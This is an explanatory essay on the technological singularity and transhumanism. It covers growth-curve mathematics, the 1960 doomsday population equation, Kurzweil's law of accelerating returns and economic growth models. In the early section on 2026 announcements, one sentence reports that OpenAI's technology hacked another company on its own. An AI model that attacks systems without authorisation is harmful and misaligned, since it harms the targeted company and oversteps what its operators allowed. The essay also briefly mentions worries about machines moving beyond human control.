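# The Technological Singularity and Transhumanism: Two Accounts of Where Technology Is Heading

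## What do the singularity and transhumanism say about the future?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier ways of understanding human affairs stop working. In most versions, machines more intelligent than people bring it about. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Writers have used both terms since at least the 1950s, and many people have been interested in both ideas, so newcomers often mistake them for one doctrine.

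For decades the singularity was mainly a topic for futurists, science fiction authors and some computer scientists, but in 2026 business leaders took it up. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk said in January that the singularity had begun, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in July. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered it on January 1, though they admitted that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Altman made his claim days after OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who replied that the breach does not prove the singularity has arrived. The evidence needed to prove it depends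 on how the term is defined.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula breaks down. A simple example is 1/x. As x shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, the value climbs from 1 to 10 to 100, and at x = 0 there is no value, because division by zero has no meaning. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of gravity give an infinite density. In both cases the formula fails, but whatever it describes may carry on in some way that the formula does not capture.

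Accounts differ on which field futurists took the word "singularity" from. Mucci (2024), in *What is the technological singularity?*, derives it from mathematics. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, prefers the black hole as the source, because it has an event horizon, a boundary beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. The earliest known use, in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, suggests a mathematical origin. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave human history the "appearance of approaching some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point where a function breaks down, and arbitrarily close to that point the function comes as near as you like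 to every possible value.

Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence. Eden, for example, writes that von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival. But Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, and the sentence does not make clear which man said what. It gives no date or mechanism and refers only to an "appearance". It also does not mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann was one of the founders of computing. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science altogether, which does not suggest that he was predicting an explosion of knowledge.

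### Three meanings of "singularity"

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay, and it soon came to cover several different ideas. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

**Accelerating change.** The core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago, so people who judge the future by their own lifetimes underestimate how much will change. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.

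Human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far. The core claim of one view of the singularity is that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that the future will become absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. This was the original meaning of the term. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes "a point where our old models must be discarded". Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, because you must play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. The example also shows a weakness in the claim, since someone who couldn't predict any of Deep Blue's moves could still have correctly predicted that it would beat almost anybody.

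An **intelligence explosion** is a runaway process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. The core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Brain implants could also create one, if people with implants went on to design better implants. The strong version of the claim is that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

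The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong claims mostly conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to the year 2099, and also expects machines smarter than people well before then. That curve predicts a world that the horizon school calls unpredictable, and it is too slow for the explosion school, which expects progress to speed up once smarter minds do the designing. Evidence for one meaning of the singularity is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others. For example, a century of smooth improvement in computing supports the strong form of accelerating change, but is little evidence about whether a runaway will follow.

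Unpredictability is also logically distinct from abruptness and needs an argument of its own, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in a 2003 guide to transhumanism. When a dam bursts, the valley below changes in minutes, yet an engineer can map the flood years ahead. Clothing fashions change gradually, but nobody can say what they will be in thirty years.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, distinguishes nine meanings of the term and credits the threefold grouping to earlier work by Bostrom. Among the other meanings are a shift to a new form of organisation, such as a global "superorganism", and a crisis brought on by growing complexity. Another is that progress becomes infinite in finite time, which few people, if any, find plausible. Yet another, nearly the opposite of the popular notion, is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins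 to slow. People who agree on a meaning can still disagree about whether the change happens to one small group or to the whole economy, and whether it takes hours or generations.

Eden is more optimistic that the term has a stable core. He argues that every careful account that predicts a singularity by the middle of this century combines three premises, which are acceleration, a break and superintelligence, meaning minds far more capable than any human one. A person can accept some of these premises and reject others. Eden gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think that the next step would matter more than earlier steps in cosmic evolution.

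The recent announcements show why it matters to distinguish these claims. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity is here. Clark defines it in the published speech (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*) as AI speeding up science until humans find it hard to keep up. This is a claim about accelerating change driven by AI, and Clark's evidence fits it: AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, drugs in trials that AI largely designed, and researchers at Anthropic who produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Clark also quotes Vinge on discarding our models, but then forecasts what AI will do for science and the world economy, which is incompatible with the strong form of the horizon claim.

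### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Arguments about acceleration turn on three kinds of curve. Let X be some quantity that grows, such as technical knowledge or computing power. Sandberg discusses a simple rule for it:

speed of growth = g × X^φ

Here g is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how strongly the existing stock of X helps to produce more.

If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. X rises by a fixed percentage per period, so its doubling time stays the same and it never becomes infinite. If φ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic. The doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date.

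In an S-curve, also called logistic growth, the speed of growth is r × X × (K − X), where X is the quantity that is growing, r is a constant and K is a ceiling. The curve looks exponential while X is small, is steepest halfway to the ceiling, and then flattens. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might grow this way if the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts and the remaining ones get harder to find.

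In the table below each curve starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve with a ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.73 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 20 | 3.42 |
| 20 | 4 | no value | 3.60 |
| 40 | 16 | no meaningful value | 7.40 |
| 100 | 1,024 | no meaningful value | 9.97 |

The hyperbolic column comes from the formula 20/(20 − year). Its value takes 10 years to double, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and in year 20 the formula divides by zero. It is the only one of the three curves with a singularity in the mathematical sense. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an equation of this type to world population.

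The three columns differ by less than a tenth throughout the first ten years, so nobody could tell them apart in noisy real data from that period. But by year 19, one is more than five times as large as either of the others. Forecasters can therefore look at the same record of growth and honestly expect a break, a steady climb or a plateau.

Kurzweil's singularity rests on double exponential growth, so it does not belong in the hyperbolic column of the table. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), he says that the growth rate never becomes literally infinite, though it may look that way to someone who cannot follow such rapid change. He does think that the percentage rate itself rises. By his figures, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002. Such growth is steeper than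 that in the first column but still has a finite value at every date.

### Transhumanism

In the 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, the biologist Julian Huxley used the word for the belief that the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself as a whole, "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Huxley proposed to achieve this through education, better surroundings and techniques of spiritual development. Farman (2022) observes in *Transhumanism* that Huxley, who also held eugenicist views, made technological predictions elsewhere but left them out of the 1957 essay.

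Later transhumanists put technology at the centre. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) defines transhumanism as a movement that affirms "the possibility and desirability" of fundamentally improving the human condition, especially through technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance human capacities. This definition combines a factual claim that such technologies are possible with a moral claim that they are desirable, and experiments alone cannot settle the moral claim.

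Some transhumanists hope to become posthuman, that is, so changed by technology that they no longer count as human in the ordinary sense. Bostrom says a posthuman might be a biological person after many small improvements that add up to a profound change, an "upload" (a mind copied from a brain into a computer), or an artificial intelligence that was never human. This last case is far from Huxley's formula, in which humans transcend themselves while remaining human.

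Bostrom stresses that individuals should be free to enhance themselves or to refuse, and that others should respect either decision. He also concedes that some of the technologies could endanger the survival of the human species. He reports that transhumanists differ widely in how probable they think the singularity is, so a person can be a transhumanist without expecting it.

### The two accounts compared

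| | Singularity thesis | Transhumanism |
|---|---|---|
| Central claim | Accelerating technological change leads to a break in history, usually through machines more intelligent than people | People can and should use technology to overcome ageing, limited intelligence and other biological limits |
| Prediction or programme | A prediction, which a person may welcome or dread | A programme, which relies on the prediction that the technology will work |
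| What drives change | Feedback: better technology or greater intelligence produces more of the same | Human wishes and decisions, acting through research and medicine |
| How sudden | Anything from hours to a few decades | Step by step, and sooner for some people than for others |
| What part people play | They start the process, and in many versions lose control of it | They steer the process, and each person may decline to join |
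| What would count against it | Growth that levels off or keeps to a steady percentage; superhuman machines that fail to speed up further progress | Ageing and other limits that resist every treatment; strong moral reasons against enhancement |

Writers do not always keep to one of these two accounts. Farman finds in transhumanism both a humanist belief that we are responsible for our own future and a belief that intelligence is destined to unfold through the universe, with humans as a passing stage. Max More and Kurzweil divided along the same lines in their 2002 exchange. More, a philosopher who helped found the transhumanist movement, said that a posthuman future is likely but not inevitable, and would take hard work, wisdom and luck. Kurzweil answered that halting technological progress is "essentially impossible".

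Kurzweil is the clearest example of someone who holds both accounts. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his 2005 definition of the singularity as a future period, not an instant, in which technological change irreversibly transforms human life. According to the publisher's summary of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, people will be able to connect their brains directly with AI by 2045 and multiply their intelligence a millionfold. In this view, the singularity is itself a transhumanist event because humans are among those who gain superhuman minds.

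Neither account requires the other. More describes a version of the singularity, which he associates with the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which superintelligent machines advance beyond humans, who have no guaranteed place. A person could expect that outcome without any interest in enhancement, or dread both. More himself expects a surge, a rapid but continuous change towards a posthuman condition. Eden thinks much of the public confusion comes from using one word for two futures, one in which machines may threaten human existence and one in which people overcome disease and ageing.

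The two accounts conflict partly over timing, because step-by-step enhancement needs decades and a machine-driven break might come sooner. In his guide, Bostrom doubts that inheritable genetic enhancement will ever have a large impact. Developing it and waiting for the enhanced children to grow up would take at least forty or fifty years, and he thinks more powerful methods, including artificial intelligence, will probably arrive first. The accounts also imply different roles for human effort. If the break is coming whatever anyone does, people can only prepare for it, whereas More's posthuman future may not arrive unless people work for it.

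Some people now treat human enhancement as an answer to the singularity. Kahn reports that Musk and Altman have both talked about humans eventually needing to merge with computers, as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. This plan can work only if a usable link between brain and computer exists before the machines are beyond control, and a sudden intelligence explosion would leave the least time to build one.

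## Can steady acceleration end in a sudden break?

Exponential growth never becomes infinite, so a purely mathematical argument for a break requires growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Several writers have looked for that pattern across human history, and some have calculated the year in which growth would become infinite.

### Henry Adams and the square roots of history

The American historian Henry Adams made an early attempt to answer this question in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 and included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams borrowed the word "phase" from chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and supposed that human thought also passes through phases. In the Religious Phase, people explained the world by unseen powers. The Mechanical Phase began around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes.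 An Electric Phase would follow, and then an Ethereal Phase, in which people would think in pure mathematics.

To date the phases, Adams assumed a "law of squares". The average speed of thought in each phase is the square of the speed in the one before, as in the series 6, 36, 1296. The lengths run the other way, so that each phase lasts the square root of the number of years that the previous one lasted. With a Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900, the sums are these:

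- Religious Phase: 300 × 300 = 90,000 years, up to 1600
- Mechanical Phase: 300 years, up to 1900
- Electric Phase: √300, which Adams put at about 17.5 years, up to 1917
- Ethereal Phase: √17.5, or about 4 years, up to 1921

Adams predicted that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He allowed that the Mechanical Phase might last another hundred years, for a total of 400. The two later phases would then last √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years, and thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

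The evidence for the law of squares was thin. Adams estimated that the power available to society had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, or "doubled ten times over". But ten evenly spaced doublings in a century are ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time of ten years.

A worse problem with the arithmetic is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. Had Adams counted in months, he would have put the limit of thought in 1905, before he wrote the essay. The series also has no natural end, and thought reaches its limit in 1921 only because Adams lists no further phases. Repeated square roots approach 1, not 0, so later phases would last about 2 years, then 1.4, then 1.2, and always more than one.

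*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts Adams among the overlooked forerunners of the singularity and says he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. Adams did use the phrase, but he applied it to the twentieth century as a whole, whose value in his series is 1296 squared, or about 1.7 million, which is finite. Some critics doubt that he meant any of it seriously, according to Shaddox's *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge*.

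### A doomsday equation for population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, made a much better argument. They had a mechanism and data, and their formula does reach infinity.

Let N be the number of people and dN/dt the speed at which that number grows. Then

dN/dt = a × N

where a is growth per head, that is, births minus deaths per person per year. If a stays constant, growth is exponential. Students of animal populations usually let a fall as N rises, because crowding makes food scarcer and competition harsher. This gives an S-curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes quite well.

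Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ from fruit flies because they communicate and can form coalitions. A well-connected population plays against nature almost like a single player, and a bigger coalition may play better. So they let growth per head *rise* with population:

a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. Substituting this into the first equation gives

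dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

This is Sandberg's rule, speed of growth = g × X^φ, with φ = 1 + 1/k. For any positive k, φ is greater than 1, and growth is hyperbolic. To solve the equation, collect the N terms on one side and integrate:

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k) × (t₀ − t)

The right-hand side shrinks steadily with time and reaches zero at the date t₀. The left-hand side is 1 divided by a power of N, so it can reach zero only if N is infinite. Rearranging gives the formula

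N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

with K = (k/a₀)^k. The three engineers called t₀ "doomsday".

They then fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and the 1950s. The best fit had t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990. Since k is close to 1, the formula gives a world population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

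In 1960, 66.87 years are left. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion, compared with an actual population of about 3.0 billion. In 2020, 6.87 years are left, and the same calculation gives 26.6 billion, more than three times the actual population.

| Year | Years left | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
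| 1990 | 36.87 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 3.87 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

The formula's fit to the older data impressed its creators, who calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It works less well far from the data. It gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. It also has the population doubling between November 2025 and May 2026, which would require every woman of childbearing age to bear about four children in that half-year.

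Von Foerster did not expect this to happen. Time magazine explained in 1960 that he was using the equation to get attention for birth control. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population at a chosen level, for example through heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Its title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the date was a joke and that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

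By December 2026 that day had passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The population was already far below the formula's curve years earlier, which refutes the formula. The date itself was a weak test because its margin of error runs into 2032.

### Why population left the curve

Two re-examinations from 2025 identify where the hyperbolic pattern fails. Yakovenko, a physicist, plots 1/N against the year, where N is the population. A simple hyperbola on this graph is a straight line sloping down to zero, so departures from it are easy to see. In data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, the straight line holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Extended to zero, it implies an infinite population in 2030, close to the 1960 result.

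Before 1700 the population followed a slower curve that reaches infinity in the year 3130, so the original fit treated two different patterns as one. This also undermines the story about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I because, by Yakovenko's reconstruction, anyone extrapolating the pre-1700 trend would have missed the date predicted in 1960 by about eleven centuries.

In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) look at the growth rate instead of the population. From 206 data points, they find hyperbolic growth from about 1680 to 1966 that, if continued, would again become infinite in 2026. After 1966 the growth rate falls, and the best-fitting population curve is close to a straight line, so the world adds roughly the same number of people each year.

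The two end dates, 1966 and 2000, are compatible. In the 1960s population was growing by about 2% a year, faster than the roughly 1.5% that the 1960 formula required, so it rose above the formula's prediction. Growth then slowed, but population stayed above the prediction until the mid-1990s. Someone who watched only the total would have thought the doomsday equation still held thirty years after its mechanism had stopped working.

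The mechanism stopped because people chose to have fewer children. Demographers call this the demographic transition. As countries grow richer, death rates fall first and birth rates follow. People continued to make gains against nature by working together, and food supplies kept growing, but parents no longer used those gains to raise larger families, so a stopped rising with N in the equation.

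Yakovenko expects population to peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion, while the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. His forecast already looks wrong. It starts from 8.06 billion people in 2023, and at the recent growth of about 70 million a year, the population passes 8.23 billion by 2026. The early peak comes largely from his choice of formula, which replaces the infinity with a symmetrical hump centred on the same date. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues conclude that artificial intelligence will avoid its own singularity in the same way. Population data cannot support that conclusion, because hyperbolic population growth ended when people had smaller families, a cause that does not apply to machines.

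### How Kurzweil's equations reach infinity

Computing offers a second candidate for hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil's own equations do not produce it, as he showed in the later part of his exchange with More (More and Kurzweil print the algebra in full). He uses two quantities: V, the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He makes two assumptions:

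V = C₁ × W

dW/dt = C₂ × V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself. This growth is exponential, with φ equal to exactly 1.

Kurzweil then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, so more machines work on the problem each year. From this he derives double exponential growth. His printed solution contains a mistake, because its nested powers simplify to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly than a double exponential. Solved correctly, his equation does give a double exponential, but neither curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

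The roboticist Hans Moravec told Kurzweil in an email of February 1999 that the first assumption was too pessimistic. Independent inventions multiply one another. If a better algorithm halves the work, a better chip layout doubles the computation per circuit and a better process doubles the circuits per chip, the three together give a factor of eight, where simple addition would give much less. Computing power then grows exponentially with the number of inventions:

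V = exp(W)

If we keep the second assumption and leave out the constants, the equation becomes dW/dt = exp(W). Its solution gives computing power as V = −1/t, where time t is negative now and rises towards zero. At t = 0, computing power is infinite. Moravec noted that part of this curve "might be mistaken for exponential".

The two men agreed that Moravec's rule was too optimistic. Under that rule, the doubling time shrinks in proportion as computing power grows. But by Kurzweil's fitted formula, the computing power that $1,000 buys grew more than a hundred-trillionfold in the twentieth century, while the doubling time fell only from three years to one.

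So they looked for the weakest assumption that still leads to infinity. Moravec found that V = W² is enough. Kurzweil reached the same relation from his own starting point. If knowledge raises the power of each machine and, in the same proportion, the resources that go into machines, then total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. With the constants left out and a small term added, the solution is W = tan(t), which goes to infinity at t = π/2.

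Moravec thought the region between V = W and V = W² hard to analyse, but Sandberg's rule gives the answer for simple powers. Any φ above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time, and the value of φ only changes how long that takes. A quantity whose initial growth rate would double it every two years becomes infinite in 2.9 years if φ is 2, 29 years if φ is 1.1, and about 290 years if φ is 1.01. If φ is exactly 1, it never becomes infinite. No one can measure "knowledge" well enough to tell 1.01 from 1, so when φ is this close to 1, measurement can't establish whether there will be a singularity.

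In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) considers a quantity whose percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of its size. The result is a double exponential, which grows faster than an exponential but remains finite at every point in time. Speeding growth is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a mathematical singularity.

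Kurzweil concluded that whether the singularity is a "wall" or a "surge" depends on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". He found the infinite version hard to imagine, so he assumed that the formulas stop applying just before it.

### Growth modes instead of a single curve

World output, the value of all goods and services produced in a year, may be a better measure of technology than population. The post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong. For comparison, the last column below starts at 1,000 years and halves each time, as in a simple hyperbola.

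| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Years in a simple hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 | 500 |
| 1765 | 200 | 250 |
| 1860 | 100 | 125 |
| 1900 | 40 | 63 |
| 1940 | 40 | 31 |
| 1960 | 20 | 16 |
| 1975 | 15 | 8 |
| 1995 | 20 | 4 |

The hyperbola in the last column reaches infinity in the year 2000. The real doubling times stay fairly close to it until about 1960, then level off and lengthen. The doubling after 1995 took more than twenty years.

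In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) fits two million years of estimated world output with three successive exponential modes rather than a hyperbola: hunting, farming and industry. The doubling time is steady within each mode, and the acceleration comes from the transitions between them. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next took over. Farming largely replaced hunting, which made that transition sharp, whereas industry worked alongside farming and took over more gradually.

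On this reading, the table shows one slow changeover, from a farming economy that doubled about every 900 years to an industrial one that doubles about every 15, and no trend toward infinite growth. A break is still possible because a fourth mode might come. Growing a few hundredfold takes about eight doublings, which at fifteen years each is little more than a century. Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next hundred years, with a doubling time measured in days. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the change to take less than five years and the new economy to double every month or faster.

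The pattern is only weak evidence for the size or timing of a third changeover, because it rests on just two, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson's conclusion, as *A note on historical economic growth* quotes it, holds only if one takes the modes seriously and if the next transition resembles the old ones. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson also estimated that growth in the industrial mode was still speeding up, towards a doubling time of about six years, but the last doublings in the table show it slowing down.

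Better data might decide between a smooth hyperbola and a series of modes, since the modes require long stretches of steady growth in the distant past. But estimates of ancient output are very rough. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one participant who had published a model of long-run growth admitted that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may add little to an argument in words. The participant added that every model fits the figures if you call whatever its curve misses "error".

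### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman tried to deal with the errors directly in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a post for the funder Open Philanthropy. His model makes the growth of world output depend on the level of output and adds random shocks, so it produces a range of possible futures instead of one curve. The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, presents this as an "outside view", a forecast from the historical record alone. The inside view, based on what economists know about the present, is that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries are catching up with the richest.

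The outside view leads to a very different forecast. David Roodman's model, fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, implies an even chance that output becomes infinite by 2047, according to a reader's comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. It also implies an even chance that yearly growth reaches 30% by 2043, according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of Roodman's colleagues. Output doubles in under three years at 30% annual growth, compared with 28 years at 2.5%.

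An obvious objection is that growth has slowed since the 1960s, when it should have exploded if it had followed the hyperbola. Roodman answers in the Open Philanthropy post that each earlier slowdown in history ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. He grants that this time may be different, and that innovation in some fields, such as computer chips, is getting more expensive.

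There is a good reason to think that it *is* different, the same one that undid the doomsday equation. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. His colleague accepts that this loop produces faster-than-exponential growth. But good ideas get harder to find, so once output no longer raises the number of people, a growing population is needed just to keep growth steady. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses the same reasoning to explain how world output could accelerate over 10,000 years even though income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150.

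If that is right, Roodman's model takes its odds from a time when the loop was closed and applies them to a time when it is open. The even chance by 2047 is then conditional on something, perhaps machines that do research, taking over the role that population growth used to play.

### What an infinite value means

No population, economy or computer can be infinite, so a formula that has one of them reaching infinity on a certain date must stop being true before that date. An exponential formula gives no such deadline. In 1960, the hyperbola gave good grounds to expect that the pattern of two centuries would end within a lifetime, and it did.

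The date only marks the latest point by which the trend must change, however. Kendiukhov defends infinite values because they help to predict *when* a trend will shift, and quotes the physicists Johansen and Sornette, who regard singularities as idealizations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The population trend was due to reach infinity in 2026, but the growth rate began to fall about sixty years earlier, so a forecaster who expected the transition in 2026 would have missed it.

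The formula also does not describe what comes next. Adams saw this in 1909, though his arithmetic was faulty. He wrote that once thought reached its limit, the result might be an "indefinitely long stationary period", or human control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change of water to vapour. Roodman likewise takes the infinity in his model as a sign that the human system is unstable, and thinks it could explode, collapse or do some of both. Predicting which outcome will occur requires knowing what drives the growth and what might stop it. The doomsday equation left out contraception, schooling and the wish for smaller families, which ended the hyperbolic growth in population.

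## Does the record of past inventions show accelerating returns?

A forecaster has to know what causes a period of acceleration to predict what will follow it. Ray Kurzweil explains acceleration with his law of accelerating returns, under which each stage of evolution or technology supplies tools for the next, so the stages follow one another faster and faster. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law as an argument that the singularity is inevitable. Kurzweil supports the law with measurements of the cost of computing power and, much less convincingly, with a chart of milestones that goes back billions of years.

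### How the law works

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, describes a feedback loop in which engineers use existing computers to design better ones, which then speed up the next round of design. As a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people also spend more on improving it, and Kurzweil attributes double exponential growth to this added spending. He extends this reasoning to living things and regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution by faster means.

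He accepts that no single method improves forever. Each follows an S-curve and levels off once engineers have exhausted its potential. Researchers then switch to a new method, which follows its own S-curve. Fisher and Severini summarize the result as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last, that together make up exponential growth.

Suppose each method multiplies performance a hundredfold before it levels off. If every method takes twenty years, performance grows by about 26% a year over the long run, which is exponential. If the first takes twenty years, the second fifteen and the third ten, growth is faster than exponential. If no third method turns up, growth stops when the second levels off. So the law depends on successors arriving in time, which the shape of an S-curve doesn't guarantee.

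In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimates that the overall rate of innovation doubles every decade. By this estimate, progress in the twentieth century was equivalent to about 20 years at the rate of the year 2000, and progress in the twenty-first will be equivalent to about 20,000. You get the larger figure by counting ten years at twice the rate of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, which credits each decade with the rate it reaches only at its end. With smooth doubling the total is closer to 15,000, which hardly weakens his point.

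The historian Michael Bess thinks such doublings soon lead to absurdity. Kurzweil says that the next 20 years' worth of progress will take 14 years and the same amount after that only seven, and Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continues the series with "and so on". If each block took half as long as the one before, the blocks would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's round numbers therefore look hyperbolic, but the law he states is exponential. When the rate doubles every decade, the blocks take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total keeps growing without limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

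### The price of computation

Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, across 49 calculators and computers. It begins with the machines that processed the US censuses of 1890 and 1900 and covers five methods of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law applies only to integrated circuits. The industry took ninety years to offer the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and by 2001 it was adding another million every day. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

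In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil answers the objection that he picked machines that happened to fit his graph by asking a critic whether any calculator from about 1901 could offer better value than a computer from 2001. He says that as people add more machines, they see the small S-curves inside the trend more clearly. This is a good answer because speed and price are measurable, and anyone who finds a forgotten machine can add it. An updated version of the graph covers more than 120 years, but its seven newest points are all Nvidia graphics processors, which suit a narrower range of work than the general-purpose computers before them.

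Computing has improved exponentially for a century, through four changes of method. That gives some reason to expect a fifth change, though four is a small sample, and Kurzweil chose computing because it had grown so fast. He finds similar curves for other information technologies, such as genome sequencing. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years, but the project ended slightly ahead of schedule. These examples don't show that technology as a whole speeds up, and Kurzweil uses the milestones to support that larger claim.

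### Six epochs and a straight line

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored. In the first four, it is stored successively in the structure of atoms and molecules, in DNA, in brains, and in the design of machines and software. In the fifth, human and machine intelligence merge, and the singularity begins. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe. The last two epochs are forecasts, so only the first four can count as evidence.

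His chart, "Countdown to Singularity", starts with the origin of life, so it plots events from the second, third and fourth epochs. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. The intervals shrink from two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

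Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, shows that it is hyperbolic. A straight line of this slope on these axes means that each gap is a fixed share of the time remaining before some final date, like the doublings in the doomsday equation. Korotayev finds it puzzling that Kurzweil prints a hyperbola, the graph of 1/x, only a few pages later and does not notice the resemblance. Taken literally, the chart contradicts Kurzweil's view that the growth rate stays finite.

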